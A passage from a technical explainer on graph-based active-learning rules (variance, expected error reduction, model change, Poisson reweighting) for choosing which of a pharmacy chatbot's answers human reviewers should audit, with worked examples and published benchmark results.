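The 63% guarantee applies to the reduction in variance, so it is easy to meet when the starting variance is high. If nobody has audited any of the chain's five outputs and δ is 0.001, the total variance starts at about 1,004. The best first audit, C, leaves about 6, and the worst, A or E, leaves about 10. Even the worst audit removes 99% of the variance, so both good and bad choices meet the guarantee.

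Chen and Wei avoid this by measuring reductions from the risk that remains after the best first audit. The greedy set still achieves at least 63% of the best set's reduction from that baseline.

A more important limit is that the guarantee concerns predicted variance, which can be low where the predictions are wrong. A reviewer of the 2013 paper for NIPS, a machine learning conference, asked Ma and colleagues to make this clear. They agreed that they had proved near-optimality only for a substitute for classification error.

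The proof requires only non-negative graph weights and a finite starting risk. It doesn't require similar outputs to deserve similar verdicts. If the pharmacy shuffled its answers' features before building the graph, making the links meaningless, the 63% guarantee for greedy audits would still hold. It also holds for a graph that links the answer recommending 5 milligrams to the one recommending 50, even though auditing the safe answer then makes both rules less likely to pick the dangerous one.

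### A list fixed before the first verdict

The two scores and the covariances don't depend on verdicts, so a program can choose all 400 audits before anyone reads an answer. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008) likewise observed in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* that, for rules that use only variance, waiting for each measurement before choosing the next has no advantage if the model is fixed.

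This is convenient for a team because the program can, for example, give ten reviewers 40 outputs each at the start. The program updates the covariances after each pick, so the outputs won't be near-duplicates. A reviewer's mistake also can't change which outputs the others read.

The drawback is that reviewers can't follow up on what they find. Jun and Nowak (2016) show this in *Graph-Based Active Learning* with a chain of 18 items from two classes, plus and minus. Items 10 to 12 are minus, and the rest are plus. The program starts with the labels of items 1 and 11.

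Σ-optimality first picks items 16 and 6, which spreads the labels well. Items 1 and 6 are both plus, so the items between them probably are too. Item 11 is minus, so the class must change somewhere between items 6 and 11, and a person who saw those labels would label an item there next. Σ-optimality instead uses one of its next two picks on item 3, between items 1 and 6. Item 9 ends up in the wrong class, which labelling item 8 would have corrected.

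Σ-optimality cannot distinguish item 3 from item 8. Each is two links from one labelled item and three from another, and each scores exactly 7.5, so the choice between them is random. V-optimality has the same limitation, because neither rule uses the verdicts. For this reason, *Poisson Reweighted Laplacian Uncertainty Sampling for Graph-based Active Learning* (2022) describes both rules as primarily "explorative". Other rules use the verdicts to look for the boundary between classes.

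### Tests on networks of scholars and papers

Ji and Han reported that minimizing the total variance, a rule called V-optimality, improved on existing selection rules on several real datasets. One dataset was a network of scholars from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. Links were weighted by the number of papers two scholars wrote together, and Ji and Han labeled each scholar by hand with one of four research areas. Ma and colleagues also used DBLP in a 2012 paper. Averaged over 120 runs, V-optimality led to better predictions of research areas than random selection or a rule based on mutual information.

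Their 2013 paper added Σ-optimality and two networks of papers linked by citations, Cora and CiteSeer.

| Network | Items | Links | Classes | Accuracy with all other labels known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 1,711 | 2,898 | 4 | 84% |
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 86% |
| CiteSeer | 2,109 | 3,665 | 6 | 76% |

The last column shows a practical upper limit on accuracy, measured by having the field predict each item from the correct labels of all the others. On CiteSeer, about one in four of these predictions is still wrong.

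Ma and colleagues compared six ways to choose up to 50 items to label: Σ-optimality, V-optimality, mutual information, uncertainty sampling, expected error reduction and random selection. Uncertainty sampling picks the item whose predicted class is least clear. Expected error reduction is the rule Zhu, Lafferty and Ghahramani used in 2003.

Σ-optimality had the highest accuracy on all three networks, with a large lead during the first five to ten labels. Expected error reduction came second and caught up in some cases. In the plotted results for DBLP, no rule passed 65% accuracy within 50 labels, well below the 84% ceiling.

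The early lead might matter little to the pharmacy, which can audit 400 answers. But as a share of the pool, ten labels on DBLP correspond to about 58 of the pharmacy's 10,000 answers. All three networks are about the same size, so these experiments don't show whether to compare by number of labels or by share of the pool.

Jun and Nowak repeated the comparison on the same networks, with 50 runs on each. Σ-optimality again did better than expected error reduction at first. Expected error reduction later overtook it on DBLP and Cora, but not on CiteSeer. This fits the 18-item example: a rule that ignores labels can find the main groups quickly but is worse at locating the boundaries between them.

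Ma and colleagues also tested the rules on simulated labels, generating two classes from a model closely related to the field. Real labels may not follow the links, so a rule can do badly because the graph is wrong. The simulation largely removed that problem, and Σ-optimality still beat V-optimality on DBLP and Cora, averaged over 480 runs. Its advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on a mismatch between the graph and the real labels.

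Greedy variance minimization can work very well when a graph has two clean groups. Chen and Wei tested it on social networks of 34 karate club members and 62 dolphins. In each network, it placed every member in the correct group after two labels. The pharmacy's graph, by contrast, could contain hundreds of topics, with passes and fails in many of them.

Two features of the network experiments probably helped the graph methods. First, Ma and colleagues kept only the largest connected part of each network, which removed 1,203 of CiteSeer's 3,312 papers. An audit can't leave out answers just because they aren't linked to the rest. Second, the links were real citations and collaborations, whereas the pharmacy would have to calculate its links from a model's features.

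In their reply to the NIPS reviewers, Ma and colleagues wrote that their main assumption is that the graph forms clusters, each mostly of one class. They expected the method to work best on *scale-free* graphs, in which a few nodes have very many links. When they tried Σ-optimality with Gaussian processes on points in ordinary space, the results were unstable. A similarity graph built from features starts from the same kind of data, although the setup is different.

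### Mutual information as a rival

The simplest variance rule is to pick the most uncertain output each time. Krause and colleagues explain that this rule wastes temperature sensors because the most uncertain places tend to be far apart and along the walls, where part of the area a sensor could cover lies outside the room.

They chose sensors by *mutual information* instead, which measures how much readings at the chosen locations reduce uncertainty about the rest. On a graph, the rule divides each unaudited output's variance given the existing verdicts by the variance it would have if those verdicts were unknown but every other unaudited output were known. It picks the output with the largest ratio. In the chain, the second variance is 0.5 for C, because both its neighbours, B and D, would be known. It is 1 for B, because C would be known but A would not. The ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for C and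 0.75/1 = 0.75 for B, so mutual information also picks C. The rule has its own 63% guarantee. In the sensor experiments, it led to more accurate predictions than several standard rules, including the one that minimizes total variance.

On the networks of scholars and papers, the order was reversed, and mutual information did worse than random selection. Ma and colleagues confirmed this with independently written code and found that the rule tended to pick the centres of small groups that were almost separate from the rest of the graph. These items have a high variance given the existing labels and a low variance given their neighbours, so the ratio of the two is large, but labelling them changes few predictions elsewhere.

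If a chatbot often repeats itself, the graph of its answers could contain many groups like this. An analyst who used the rule that performed best in the sensor experiments could then do worse than one who picked answers at random.

### Larger pools

Both rules require storing the full covariance matrix and updating it after every pick. For 9,600 answers, the matrix takes about 0.7 gigabytes of memory at eight bytes an entry, which a laptop can handle. For 250,000 conversations, the number in each run of Anthropic's pilot, it would take 500 gigabytes. *Topology-Aware Active Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists this requirement as a disadvantage of the two rules.

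A common shortcut keeps only the Laplacian eigenvectors that describe the broadest patterns in the graph. *Dirichlet Active Learning* (2023) used 50 of them on its larger datasets. V-optimality seemed largely unaffected, but Σ-optimality did worse relative to other rules than it had on smaller datasets, possibly because of the approximation. The advantage that Ma and colleagues found for Σ-optimality on networks of about 2,000 items may therefore not carry over to a large pool.

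Li and colleagues offer a faster method for reducing the total variance. It estimates the scores with random projections and fast equation solvers, so its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of links. The method keeps nearly the same guarantee and worked on networks of more than a million nodes. But it speeds up V-optimality, not the rule that classified better in the experiments.

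### The nearest test on AI systems

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) used variance reduction to choose which capabilities of an AI model to test. It placed similar capabilities close together in a space and predicted the model's scores with a Gaussian process. The program started with two randomly chosen capabilities, then picked others either by their variance or by how much testing them would reduce the total variance. Total variance reduction, the counterpart of V-optimality, worked particularly well on a fairly small set of capabilities.

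The result suggests that variance rules can be useful for studying AI systems when nearby items behave alike. But each item was a whole capability with a score, and such scores probably vary more smoothly than pass-or-fail verdicts on individual answers.

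## How can the verdicts already given guide the next audit?

V-optimality and Σ-optimality select the same answers for audit whatever the verdicts are. Other selection rules use each verdict to update their scores, so a failure in one part of the graph can change which answer reviewers audit next. Some of these rules estimate how many predictions would still be wrong after an audit, and others estimate how much the audit would change the predictions. Researchers have tested both kinds on artificial data, images, documents, networks and medical records, but none of the tests described here used AI outputs.

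### Expected error reduction

The rule that Zhu, Lafferty and Ghahramani proposed in 2003 starts by estimating the number of wrong predictions. Suppose the program classes output i as a fail when its harmonic prediction h_i is above 0.5. If h_i is the true probability of a fail, the chance that this class is wrong is the smaller of h_i and 1 − h_i. The *estimated risk* is the sum over the unaudited outputs:

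R(h) = Σ_i min(h_i, 1 − h_i).

In the chain from A to E, where A has passed and E has failed, the predictions for B, C and D are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The estimated risk is 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1, or one wrong prediction on average.

The program then looks one audit ahead. For each unaudited output k, it calculates what the predictions would become if k failed and if k passed, and works out the risk in each case. It averages the two risks using its current prediction for k:

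R(k) = h_k × R(h if k fails) + (1 − h_k) × R(h if k passes).

The next audit is the output with the lowest average. On the chain, the calculation gives:

| Next audit | Chance of a fail | Risk left after a fail | Risk left after a pass | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three outputs tie on the expected number of misclassifications, although V-optimality ranks C first. An audit of C always settles one of its neighbours and leaves the other with a 0.5 chance of failing. An audit of B has a one-in-four chance of settling both C and D, because a fail at B would put them between two fails. If B passes, C and D each have a one-in-three chance of being misclassified.

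Uncertainty sampling also uses the verdicts, but only to find the output whose prediction is closest to 0.5. Suppose an answer about parking is linked to one pass and one fail, so its prediction is 0.5. A central refund answer has a prediction of 1/3, and so do five more refund answers linked only to it. The estimated risk is 0.5 + 6 × 1/3 = 2.5. Uncertainty sampling picks the parking answer, which lowers the risk to 2. Expected error reduction picks the central refund answer. Its verdict also becomes the prediction for the other five, so the risk falls to 0.5.

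The 2003 experiments showed this difference. On newsgroup posts, uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection, while expected error reduction did well. Expected error reduction also learned an artificial chessboard pattern of 400 points with about 15 queries.

### Where the estimated risk is falsely zero

The rule has a serious weakness when all nearby verdicts agree. If A and E had both passed, the harmonic predictions for B, C and D would be 0. The estimated risk would also be 0, so no audit could reduce it, and the rule would give no basis for choosing which output to audit next.

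An audit with rare failures would begin in this state. Until a reviewer finds the first failure, every answer connected to a verdict has a prediction of 0, so the program has to break ties at random. With a failure rate of 3%, the pharmacy would need about 33 random audits on average to find one failure. There is a 22% chance that the first 50 would find none.

Once expected error reduction has found both classes, it can concentrate too heavily on the boundary between them. In Jun and Nowak's 18-item chain, which starts with labels for items 1 and 11, it uses its first four queries on items 6, 8, 9 and 10. These locate the boundary exactly, between items 9 and 10. But the rule never queries anything to the right of item 11, where it predicts minus with certainty for every item, and it gets items 13 to 18, a third of the chain, wrong.

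The same thing happened on a 10-by-10 grid with two separate blocks of positive items. Expected error reduction had very low accuracy during the first half of the queries. It chose items at random until it found a positive one, then traced the edge of that block because it had no evidence that the other block existed. By the end it was the most accurate rule, because it had used few queries on exploration.

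### The two-step rule

Jun and Nowak's remedy keeps the look-ahead calculation but replaces the probabilities. Their *two-step approximation* starts from the model in which every verdict must be a pass or a fail, coded as −1 and 1. The exact probability that output k fails requires a sum over every combination of the other unread verdicts. Two steps avoid this:

1. Replace the sum with its largest term, which belongs to the combination with the lowest energy.
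2. Let the other outputs take any real values, so that a program can find the lowest energy by solving linear equations.

The program does this once with k fixed as a fail and once with k fixed as a pass. The difference between the two energies gives the probability:

P(k fails) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−2μ_k / c_kk)),

where μ_k is the harmonic prediction on the scale from −1 to 1, so μ_k = 2h_k − 1, and c_kk is the predicted variance. A high variance brings the probability closer to 0.5.

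If A and E have both passed, μ is −1 for B, C and D. The formula then gives C a 12% chance of failing, and B and D about 6.5% each. The estimated risk is 0.25 instead of 0, so there is again a reason to audit something.

In the 18-item chain, the two-step rule queries items 6, 8, 13 and 16, the same four selected using the exact probabilities. All the resulting classes are correct if item 12, which lies exactly halfway between a minus and a plus, counts as a minus.

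In Jun and Nowak's tests on DBLP, Cora and CiteSeer, the two-step rule matched Σ-optimality early on and later matched or beat expected error reduction. On the grid, it performed well on average but wasn't the best method at every stage.

With this approach, the scale of the link weights matters. Multiplying every weight by 0.1 raises C's chance of failing between two passes from 12% to 45%, even though the harmonic predictions stay the same. Jun and Nowak found that the scale changes the balance between exploring the graph and refining known boundaries. They did not rescale their weights and left the tuning for later work, since a setting is hard to tune while choosing which items to label. The pharmacy would have the same difficulty, because it would have to set the scale before it had many verdicts.

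### Expected model change

The other family of rules selects the audit expected to change the predictions most. *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) explains that a model can learn the most from the samples that change it most, and *Active learning for building energy models* gives a useful setting for this reasoning. The change can be measured in a model's internal parameters or in its outputs. *Selecting Influential Examples* (Freytag, Rodner and Denzler, 2014) proposed measuring it in the outputs, which also takes account of how the data are distributed.

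Berberidis and Giannakis developed several versions for Gaussian fields. They code passes as −1 and fails as 1, and take (1 + μ_i)/2 as the chance that output i fails. The expected squared difference between the verdict and its prediction, μ_i, is then 1 − μ_i², which is 1 when a pass and a fail are equally likely and 0 when either is certain.

Their most direct measure counts *flips*, the other outputs whose predicted class would change. Flips are easy to understand, but the count leaves out any change that doesn't cross the cutoff, and it depends on how the program treats ties. In the chain from A to E, C is exactly at the cutoff, and the paper's rule classes it as a pass. Because of this rule, the expected number of flips is 0.25 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.75 for D, even though B and D are mirror images.

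The other main measures use the size of the changes. Leaving out constant factors that don't affect the ranking, they are:

| Measure | Score for output i |
|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new fields | (1 − μ_i²) / c_ii |
| Total variation, which adds up the sizes of the changes | (1 − μ_i²) × Σ_t c_it / c_ii |
| Mean-square deviation, which adds up their squares | (1 − μ_i²) × Σ_t c_it² / c_ii² |

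*KL divergence* measures how different two probability distributions are. Here it depends only on how surprising the verdict on i would be relative to its variance, so an output doesn't score higher for influencing many others. In the chain, B, C and D have equal scores. Berberidis and Giannakis also describe a version that adds up the information a verdict gives about each of the other verdicts, but this requires a look-ahead calculation for every output.

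Total variation and mean-square deviation do count the other outputs, so they can separate items 3 and 8 in Jun and Nowak's chain, which tied under Σ-optimality. Item 3 lies between two pluses, so μ is 1 and its total variation score is 0. Item 8 lies between a plus and a minus and scores 2.4. A program using total variation would pick item 8 or one of the three other items with the same score, all of which are next to a possible boundary.

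### How model change relates to the variance rules

The V-optimality score is also an expected squared change in the predictions, but it uses a different estimate of how surprising the verdict will be. V-optimality uses the field's variance, c_ii. Mean-square deviation replaces this with 1 − μ_i², the variance of a verdict that can only be −1 or 1. The relation is

mean-square deviation = V-optimality score × (1 − μ_i²) / c_ii.

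This replacement largely removes V-optimality's preference for outliers. In the earlier example, the isolated parking answer had a variance of 10 and a V-optimality score of 10, while the central refund answer had a variance of 1 and a score of 6. If both had a prediction of 0 on the new scale, their mean-square deviation scores would be 1 and 6. The parking answer would score lower because a verdict on it can change only one prediction, however large its variance is.

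Model-change rules can wrongly favour outliers. *Fair Active Learning* (2021), a study of insurance data, points out that an outlier may seem informative because its label has a large effect on a model's parameters. Measuring changes in predictions across the pool avoids much of this problem, since an isolated output has few neighbours to affect.

For total variation, the correct relation is

total variation = (1 − μ_i²) × √(Σ-optimality score / c_ii).

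Berberidis and Giannakis omit the square root when they compare the two rules, so using their comparison as a formula can change the ranking. Suppose one output has an uncertainty factor of 1 and a ratio Σ_t c_it / c_ii of 2, while another has values of 0.36 and 4. Their correct scores are 2 and 1.44, so the first output ranks higher. Without the square root, the scores are 4 and 5.76, and the order reverses. The paper's direct formula for total variation gives the right ranking, because its only errors are constant factors.

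### Discounting early predictions

A model-change score relies on the current predictions, which may be poor at the start. If the only verdicts are passes and δ is zero, every μ is −1 and every score above is zero. Berberidis and Giannakis therefore reduce the weight of early predictions. At audit t, they replace the predicted chance of a fail with

a_t × 0.5 + (1 − a_t) × (1 + μ_i)/2,

where a_t starts near 1 and falls as verdicts accumulate. In several experiments they set a_t to 1/√t. That makes it 1 for the first audit, 0.5 for the fourth, 0.1 for the hundredth and 0.05 for the pharmacy's last.

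The formula they give for the adjusted mean-square deviation is

[0.5a_t + (1 − a_t)(1 − μ_i²) / c_ii] × V-optimality score.

At a_t = 1, this formula ranks outputs exactly as V-optimality does. The verdicts gain influence as a_t falls to 0. The formula doesn't follow from the adjusted probabilities, because averaging the squared changes with those probabilities as weights replaces 1 − μ_i² with 1 + (2a_t − 1)μ_i².

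The two formulas can give very different results. With a_t = 1, the derived factor is 1 + μ_i², which is highest where the field's prediction is most confident. This is because a verdict that contradicts a confident prediction would cause a large change, and the adjusted probabilities give that verdict an even chance. With a_t = 0.5, the factor is the same for every output. An analyst who wants a gradual shift from V-optimality to mean-square deviation should use the published formula and treat it as a blend of two rules.

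The researchers also tried choosing some audits at random, less often as time went on. This greatly improved uncertainty sampling but suited the other rules less well, because random choices ignore the graph. They also tried scoring each output by the smaller of the changes that a pass and a fail would cause, but the results were unsatisfactory.

### Tests of expected model change

On a grid like Jun and Nowak's, total variation with a_t = 1/√t matched the two-step rule. V-optimality and Σ-optimality were fairly accurate after a few samples, but the rules that used labels overtook them later. Expected error reduction again got stuck in one of the two positive regions.

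A second artificial network had 1,000 nodes in three clusters, each containing a single class. This structure is close to ideal for rules that use only the graph, such as V-optimality and Σ-optimality, which reached 90% accuracy with five labels. Even so, total variation and mean-square deviation did better between five and ten labels.

Berberidis and Giannakis also used six small datasets, including medical records and radar measurements, for which they had to build the graph from features. This is closer to an audit than using a citation network. Total variation and mean-square deviation did about as well as the competing rules or better. However, they chose the cutoff for weak links that gave one of the methods its highest accuracy, which requires the correct labels. The pharmacy wouldn't have those labels before its audit, so these results may be too optimistic about graphs built from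 features.

On Cora, total variation did as well as Σ-optimality, expected error reduction and the two-step rule, and on CiteSeer it did slightly better. On a network of 1,490 political blogs, Σ-optimality did poorly, while mean-square deviation was at least as accurate as the two-step rule. The main advantage of the new rules in these tests was speed.

### The smallest change

Another research group had more success with a rule based on the smaller of the two possible changes. The rule picks the output for which even the less influential verdict would change the predictions a lot. Miller, Li and Bertozzi introduced it in *Efficient Graph-Based Active Learning with Probit Likelihood via Gaussian Approximations* (2020), and Miller and Bertozzi extended it to larger datasets and more than two classes in *Model-Change Active Learning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021).

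For a field with noisy verdicts, the score of output k is

|μ_k − sign(μ_k)| × √(Σ_t c_kt²) / (c_kk + γ²),

where γ² is the variance of the verdict noise and sign(μ_k) is −1 or 1. The first term measures the distance from the prediction to the verdict that the model already considers more likely. An output gets a low score if one of its verdicts would be no surprise.

With no noise, C scores 1.22 in the chain from A to E, while B and D each score 0.62. The rule therefore picks C, as V-optimality does, but the three outputs are equally useful under expected error reduction.

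The score also depends on distance from existing verdicts, because both papers add a small δ term to the Laplacian, which pulls predictions towards 0. On the very long chain described earlier, where δ is 0.01 and the only verdict is at one end, the first term in the score is 0.10 for the audited output's neighbour and 0.63 for the output ten links away. Berberidis and Giannakis add the same kind of term, so the term doesn't explain why the rule worked for Miller's group but not for them. However, the two groups used different models for the verdicts.

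In both papers, the rule also works with models designed for classification. Squared error penalizes a prediction of 3 for an output whose verdict is 1, even though 3 is on the correct side of the cutoff. *Logistic* and *probit* models avoid this by turning values into class probabilities. These models don't produce normal distributions, so the researchers use a *Laplace approximation*, a normal distribution with the same peak and the same curvature at that peak. They then estimate each look-ahead result with one step of Newton's method instead of refitting the model. The variances from these approximations depend on the verdicts, unlike those in the basic field.

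### Results on points and images

The 2020 paper tested the rule on 2,000 points in a checkerboard pattern, starting with ten labels and adding 200. Model change was among the most accurate rules, and its choices covered both the squares and the boundaries between them. V-optimality selected representative points in the squares but neglected the boundaries. Expected error reduction on the harmonic field missed some squares, which it had not done on Zhu, Lafferty and Ghahramani's chessboard. It did much better with a probit model, so the harmonic predictions were partly responsible for its poor exploration.

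Miller and colleagues tested the rules on sorting 4,000 images of handwritten digits into odd and even. Expected error reduction was the most accurate, but model change came close and needed less computing. The best rule therefore depended on both the dataset and the model behind the rule.

Miller and Bertozzi's *Binary-Clusters* dataset contains artificial groups of points in different sizes and positions. On this dataset, V-optimality and Σ-optimality improved quickly at first but levelled off, while model change started slightly more slowly and ended with higher accuracy. This may be because V-optimality kept choosing points spread evenly across the whole area, whereas model change also chose many near the boundaries.

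This comparison mixes the effect of the selection rule with the effect of the classifier, because each rule's accuracy was measured with its own classifier. The variance rules used harmonic predictions, while model change used a regression or probit model. The later tests adapted the variance rules to the regression model, which makes some of the comparisons fairer.

Those tests used three image datasets:

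| Dataset | Items | Task |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 images | Identify handwritten digits |
| Salinas A | 7,138 pixels | Identify six types of plant cover |
| Urban | 94,249 pixels | Identify six surface materials, such as asphalt and grass |

The last two are *hyperspectral* images, which record many wavelengths of light for each pixel. The program started with two labels per class and added 500 more in batches of five. Accuracy rose fastest and finished highest on all three datasets when model change was used with a *cross-entropy* model, which predicts a probability for each class. On MNIST and Urban, the cross-entropy model started with lower accuracy than the regression model but soon overtook it. The results are averages over only five runs.

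The batches were also meant to avoid near-duplicates. For each one, the program drew a random 10% of the unlabelled items and took the five with the highest scores. If ten of the pharmacy's reviewers worked at once, a random 10% of the pool would still contain about six of the 60 refund answers, and if those six scored highest, six reviewers could receive nearly the same answer.

### Spectral truncation

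Miller and Bertozzi handled 94,249 pixels by keeping only the graph's broadest patterns, which they call *spectral truncation*. This is the shortcut mentioned earlier for large pools. The patterns are eigenvectors of the Laplacian, scaled to length 1, and each pattern's eigenvalue is its energy. The broadest patterns have the lowest eigenvalues and change slowly from neighbour to neighbour.

In the chain from A to E, the first pattern has the same value everywhere and an eigenvalue of 0. The second falls steadily from 0.60 at A, through 0.37, 0 and −0.37, to −0.60 at E, with an eigenvalue of 0.38. The last switches sign at every link and has an eigenvalue of 3.62. If the program keeps the first M patterns, it can write the predictions as

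f = α_1 v_1 + … + α_M v_M,

where v_m is a pattern and α_m is its weight. The program then has to estimate M weights instead of one value per output, and its covariance matrix has M rows and columns.

For a pool of 250,000 conversations, storing 50 patterns would take about 0.1 gigabytes of memory instead of 500 gigabytes. Miller and Bertozzi used a normalized Laplacian, which adjusts for each item's total link weight, but the principle is the same.

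The truncated field cannot represent fine detail. With only the first two patterns, predictions along the chain can only rise or only fall, so C could not be a clear fail between two clear passes. A pharmacy answer recommending a dangerous dose could be this kind of exception. The hyperspectral images suit the method better because large groups of pixels share a material. Good results on those images don't show that 50 patterns would be enough to find isolated errors among chatbot answers.

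### Computing costs

For a pool of N outputs with pass/fail verdicts, the main computing requirements grow as follows. The figures for the rules based on a full field come from Berberidis and Giannakis.

| Rule | Work to choose one audit | Work to update after it | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | N | number of links | N + number of links |
| Expected error reduction, two-step rule | N² | N² | N² |
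| Total variation, mean-square deviation | N | N² | N² |

Expected error reduction and the two-step rule take the most computation because they calculate a full set of predictions for each possible verdict on each output. Total variation and mean-square deviation ran about 100 times faster on the citation networks and about ten times faster on the political blogs, which have only two classes. The pharmacy's pass/fail audit also has two classes, so the difference there would probably be closer to ten times.

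Any of these rules would be fast enough for the pharmacy. With 9,600 unread answers, expected error reduction requires about 184 million updated predictions for each choice. A laptop can do that many simple calculations in seconds, while a reviewer takes six minutes to read an answer. At 250,000 conversations, memory becomes the bigger obstacle. Spectral truncation removes it, but the faster scores don't, because they use the same covariance matrix.

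### When is a large change an improvement?

Model-change rules assume that moving the predictions tends to make them better. *Active and Incremental Learning with Weak Supervision* (2020) describes the expected change in a model's outputs as an upper bound on the reduction in future risk. If a prediction moves by 0.1, for example, its distance from the correct verdict can shrink by at most 0.1. Only a large change can therefore bring a large improvement, but it could also make the predictions much worse.

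*An Interactive Visualization Tool for Understanding Active Learning* (2021) separately checks whether a new label changed any test predictions and how the old and new predictions compare with the correct answers. Some predictions can get worse even when the total error falls.

In a Gaussian field, the condition for an improvement is simple if we measure squared error. Suppose a verdict on C moves the prediction for B by d, while B's actual chance of failing moves by r × d. If B's earlier prediction was correct, its expected squared error falls by

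(2r − 1)d².

If the field is right, r is 1 and the error falls by d². Auditing the output with the largest expected squared change should then reduce squared error most. If the two verdicts are unrelated, r is 0 and the error rises by d². The change reduces the error only if r is greater than one half.

For example, a fail at C moves B's prediction from 0.25 to 0.5. If B's actual chance of failing is now 0.5, its expected squared error falls by 0.0625. If the chance is still 0.25, the error rises by the same amount. If the chance is 0.375, the error stays the same. A model-change rule gives C the same score in all three cases, because it calculates the change from the graph without using B's actual chance of failing.

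Expected error reduction doesn't avoid this problem, because it also uses the field to estimate the errors that would remain. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning* (2019) likewise criticizes expected model change and several other standard rules for predicting a label's impact with the same model the label is meant to improve. More verdicts may correct a poor starting prediction, but they don't fix links between answers that have little to do with each other.

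The pharmacy could test whether the chosen audits improve the field's predictions by comparing the predictions with verdicts from a separate random sample, which it would keep out of the field. But if it set aside 100 of its 400 audits for this sample and 3% of answers fail, the sample would contain about three failures, so the test would detect only a large effect on the predictions for failed answers.

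## How does the choice reach parts of the graph nobody has audited?

Rules that select answers near the boundary between passes and fails only work where reviewers have found both. Suppose the pharmacy's staff have failed some refund answers and passed some answers about opening hours. The pool also holds 40 answers about children's medicines, whose only links to other answers are weak ones to the opening-hours answers. Every random walk that leaves these 40 ends at a pass, so their harmonic predictions are 0. A rule that selects the answer with the prediction nearest 0.5 would never reach them, even if all 40 gave the adult dose.

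Researchers call reading unfamiliar parts of the pool *exploration* and refining known boundaries *exploitation*. Accuracy figures can understate the need to explore. Getting all 40 answers wrong would lower the pharmacy's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, but they might be the only answers that could harm a child.

In *Poisson Reweighted Laplacian Uncertainty Sampling for Graph-based Active Learning*, Kevin Miller and Jeff Calder tested uncertainty sampling on a ring of eight clusters of 300 points each, with the two classes alternating around the ring. The method started with one label per class and added 100 more, but its accuracy averaged about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the run they plotted, it chose points on the boundaries between a few clusters and missed other clusters completely.

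Uncertainty sampling may choose poorly because of how programs measure uncertainty. In *Uncertainty for Active Learning on Graphs*, Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) found that it did much worse than other strategies at classifying items in a graph. They also proved that it chooses well when it uses the true uncertainty, calculated from the process that generated the data.

### When verdicts are very few

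The harmonic prediction is a poor measure of uncertainty early in an audit. On a large graph with few verdicts, a random walk takes so many steps to reach one that where it started hardly matters. It is then most likely to end at whichever audited output has the most link weight. Nearly every unread output gets about the same prediction,

Σ_k D_kk y_k / Σ_k D_kk,

where k runs over the audited outputs and D_kk is the total link weight of output k. Only near an audited output does the prediction rise or fall sharply to meet the verdict.

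*Poisson Learning* (Calder, Cook and colleagues, 2020) tests the harmonic method on 10,000 random points in a square, with one labelled 0 and another labelled 1. Almost all the other predictions are very close to 0.5, with a spike at each labelled point. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the method was right about 16% of the time with one label per digit, and about 95% of the time with 16 labels per digit (0.23% of the images).

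The spikes still contain useful information. When Calder and colleagues subtracted the constant before choosing a class, accuracy with one label per digit rose from 16% to 85.9%. Suppose the pharmacy has one pass with a total link weight of 30 and one fail with a total link weight of 10. Nearly every prediction is then about 0.25, so a cutoff of 0.5 passes almost everything, and subtracting the constant moves the cutoff to 0.25.

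That corrects the classes but not the choice of audits. Most predictions are 0.25, and the only ones near 0.5 are for outputs right beside the failed answer, where the prediction rises towards 1. Uncertainty sampling would therefore pick one of those outputs for the next audit.

At MNIST's rate of 0.23%, the pharmacy would leave this stage after about 23 audits. The same 400 audits would cover only 0.16% of 250,000 conversations, so a pool that large might never leave it. But the threshold depends on the graph, and none of these studies measured it for chatbot answers.

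### Making links heavier near verdicts

Miller and Calder keep the verdicts fixed and change the links. Each output i has a pair of scores, u_i, one for pass and one for fail. An audited pass has the scores (1, 0) and an audited fail has (0, 1). The program chooses the remaining scores to minimise

Σ_i Σ_j γ_i γ_j w_ij ‖u_i − u_j‖² + τ Σ_i ‖u_i‖²,

where the last sum covers only unaudited outputs, and ‖u_i‖ is the length, or *norm*, of the pair: √(pass² + fail²).

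The multiplier γ makes links heavier near verdicts. It solves a version of Poisson's equation, which gives the method its name, *Poisson reweighting*:

Σ_j w_ij (γ_i − γ_j) = a_i − m/N.

Here a_i is 1 if output i has a verdict and 0 otherwise, m is the number of audits, and N is the size of the pool. In the electrical analogy, one unit of current enters at each audited output and drains equally through every output in the pool, and γ is the voltage. The equation determines γ only up to an additive constant, which the analyst sets so that every γ is positive.

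In the chain from A to E, suppose only A has a verdict and the smallest γ is 1. The values of γ from A to E are then 3, 2.2, 1.6, 1.2 and 1. The link between A and B, which had weight 1, now has weight 3 × 2.2 = 6.6, while the link between D and E has weight 1.2. A random walk at B moves to A 65% of the time instead of 50%. Walks drift towards audited outputs, so they tend to end while their starting point still matters.

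The second term, with weight τ, pulls both scores towards 0 as the distance from a verdict grows. It works like the sink, but it doesn't favour passes, because the program compares two scores that both shrink. Without reweighting, the output ten links from the only fail on the very long chain described earlier would have a fail score of 0.37 and a pass score of 0, so it would now count as a fail.

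### Auditing where both scores are small

The selection rule, *minimum-norm sampling*, picks the output whose two scores have the smallest norm. If τ is 0, the scores add up to 1, so the norm is 1 where all the nearby verdicts agree and 0.71 where passes and fails balance. The rule then picks the output whose prediction is nearest 0.5. If τ is positive, an output far from every verdict has two small scores, so it can be picked first.

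For outputs spread evenly along a line, with one output per unit of length, Miller and Calder derive the smallest norm in the gap between two neighbouring audits. For a gap of length M it is

- 1 / cosh(√τ M/2) if the two verdicts agree
- 0.71 / cosh(√τ M/2) if they differ.

Suppose a gap of length 10 lies between two passes, and a gap of length 2, the boundary, lies between a pass and a fail. The rule selects the gap with the smaller norm. With τ = 0, the long gap has a norm of 1 and the boundary has a norm of 0.71, so the rule selects the boundary. With τ = 0.1, the norms are 0.39 and 0.67, so it selects the long gap first. If that audit is also a pass, it leaves two gaps of length 5, each with a norm of 0.75, and the next audit goes to the boundary. With τ at 0.02 or below, the first audit would go to the boundary however close together the pass and the fail were.

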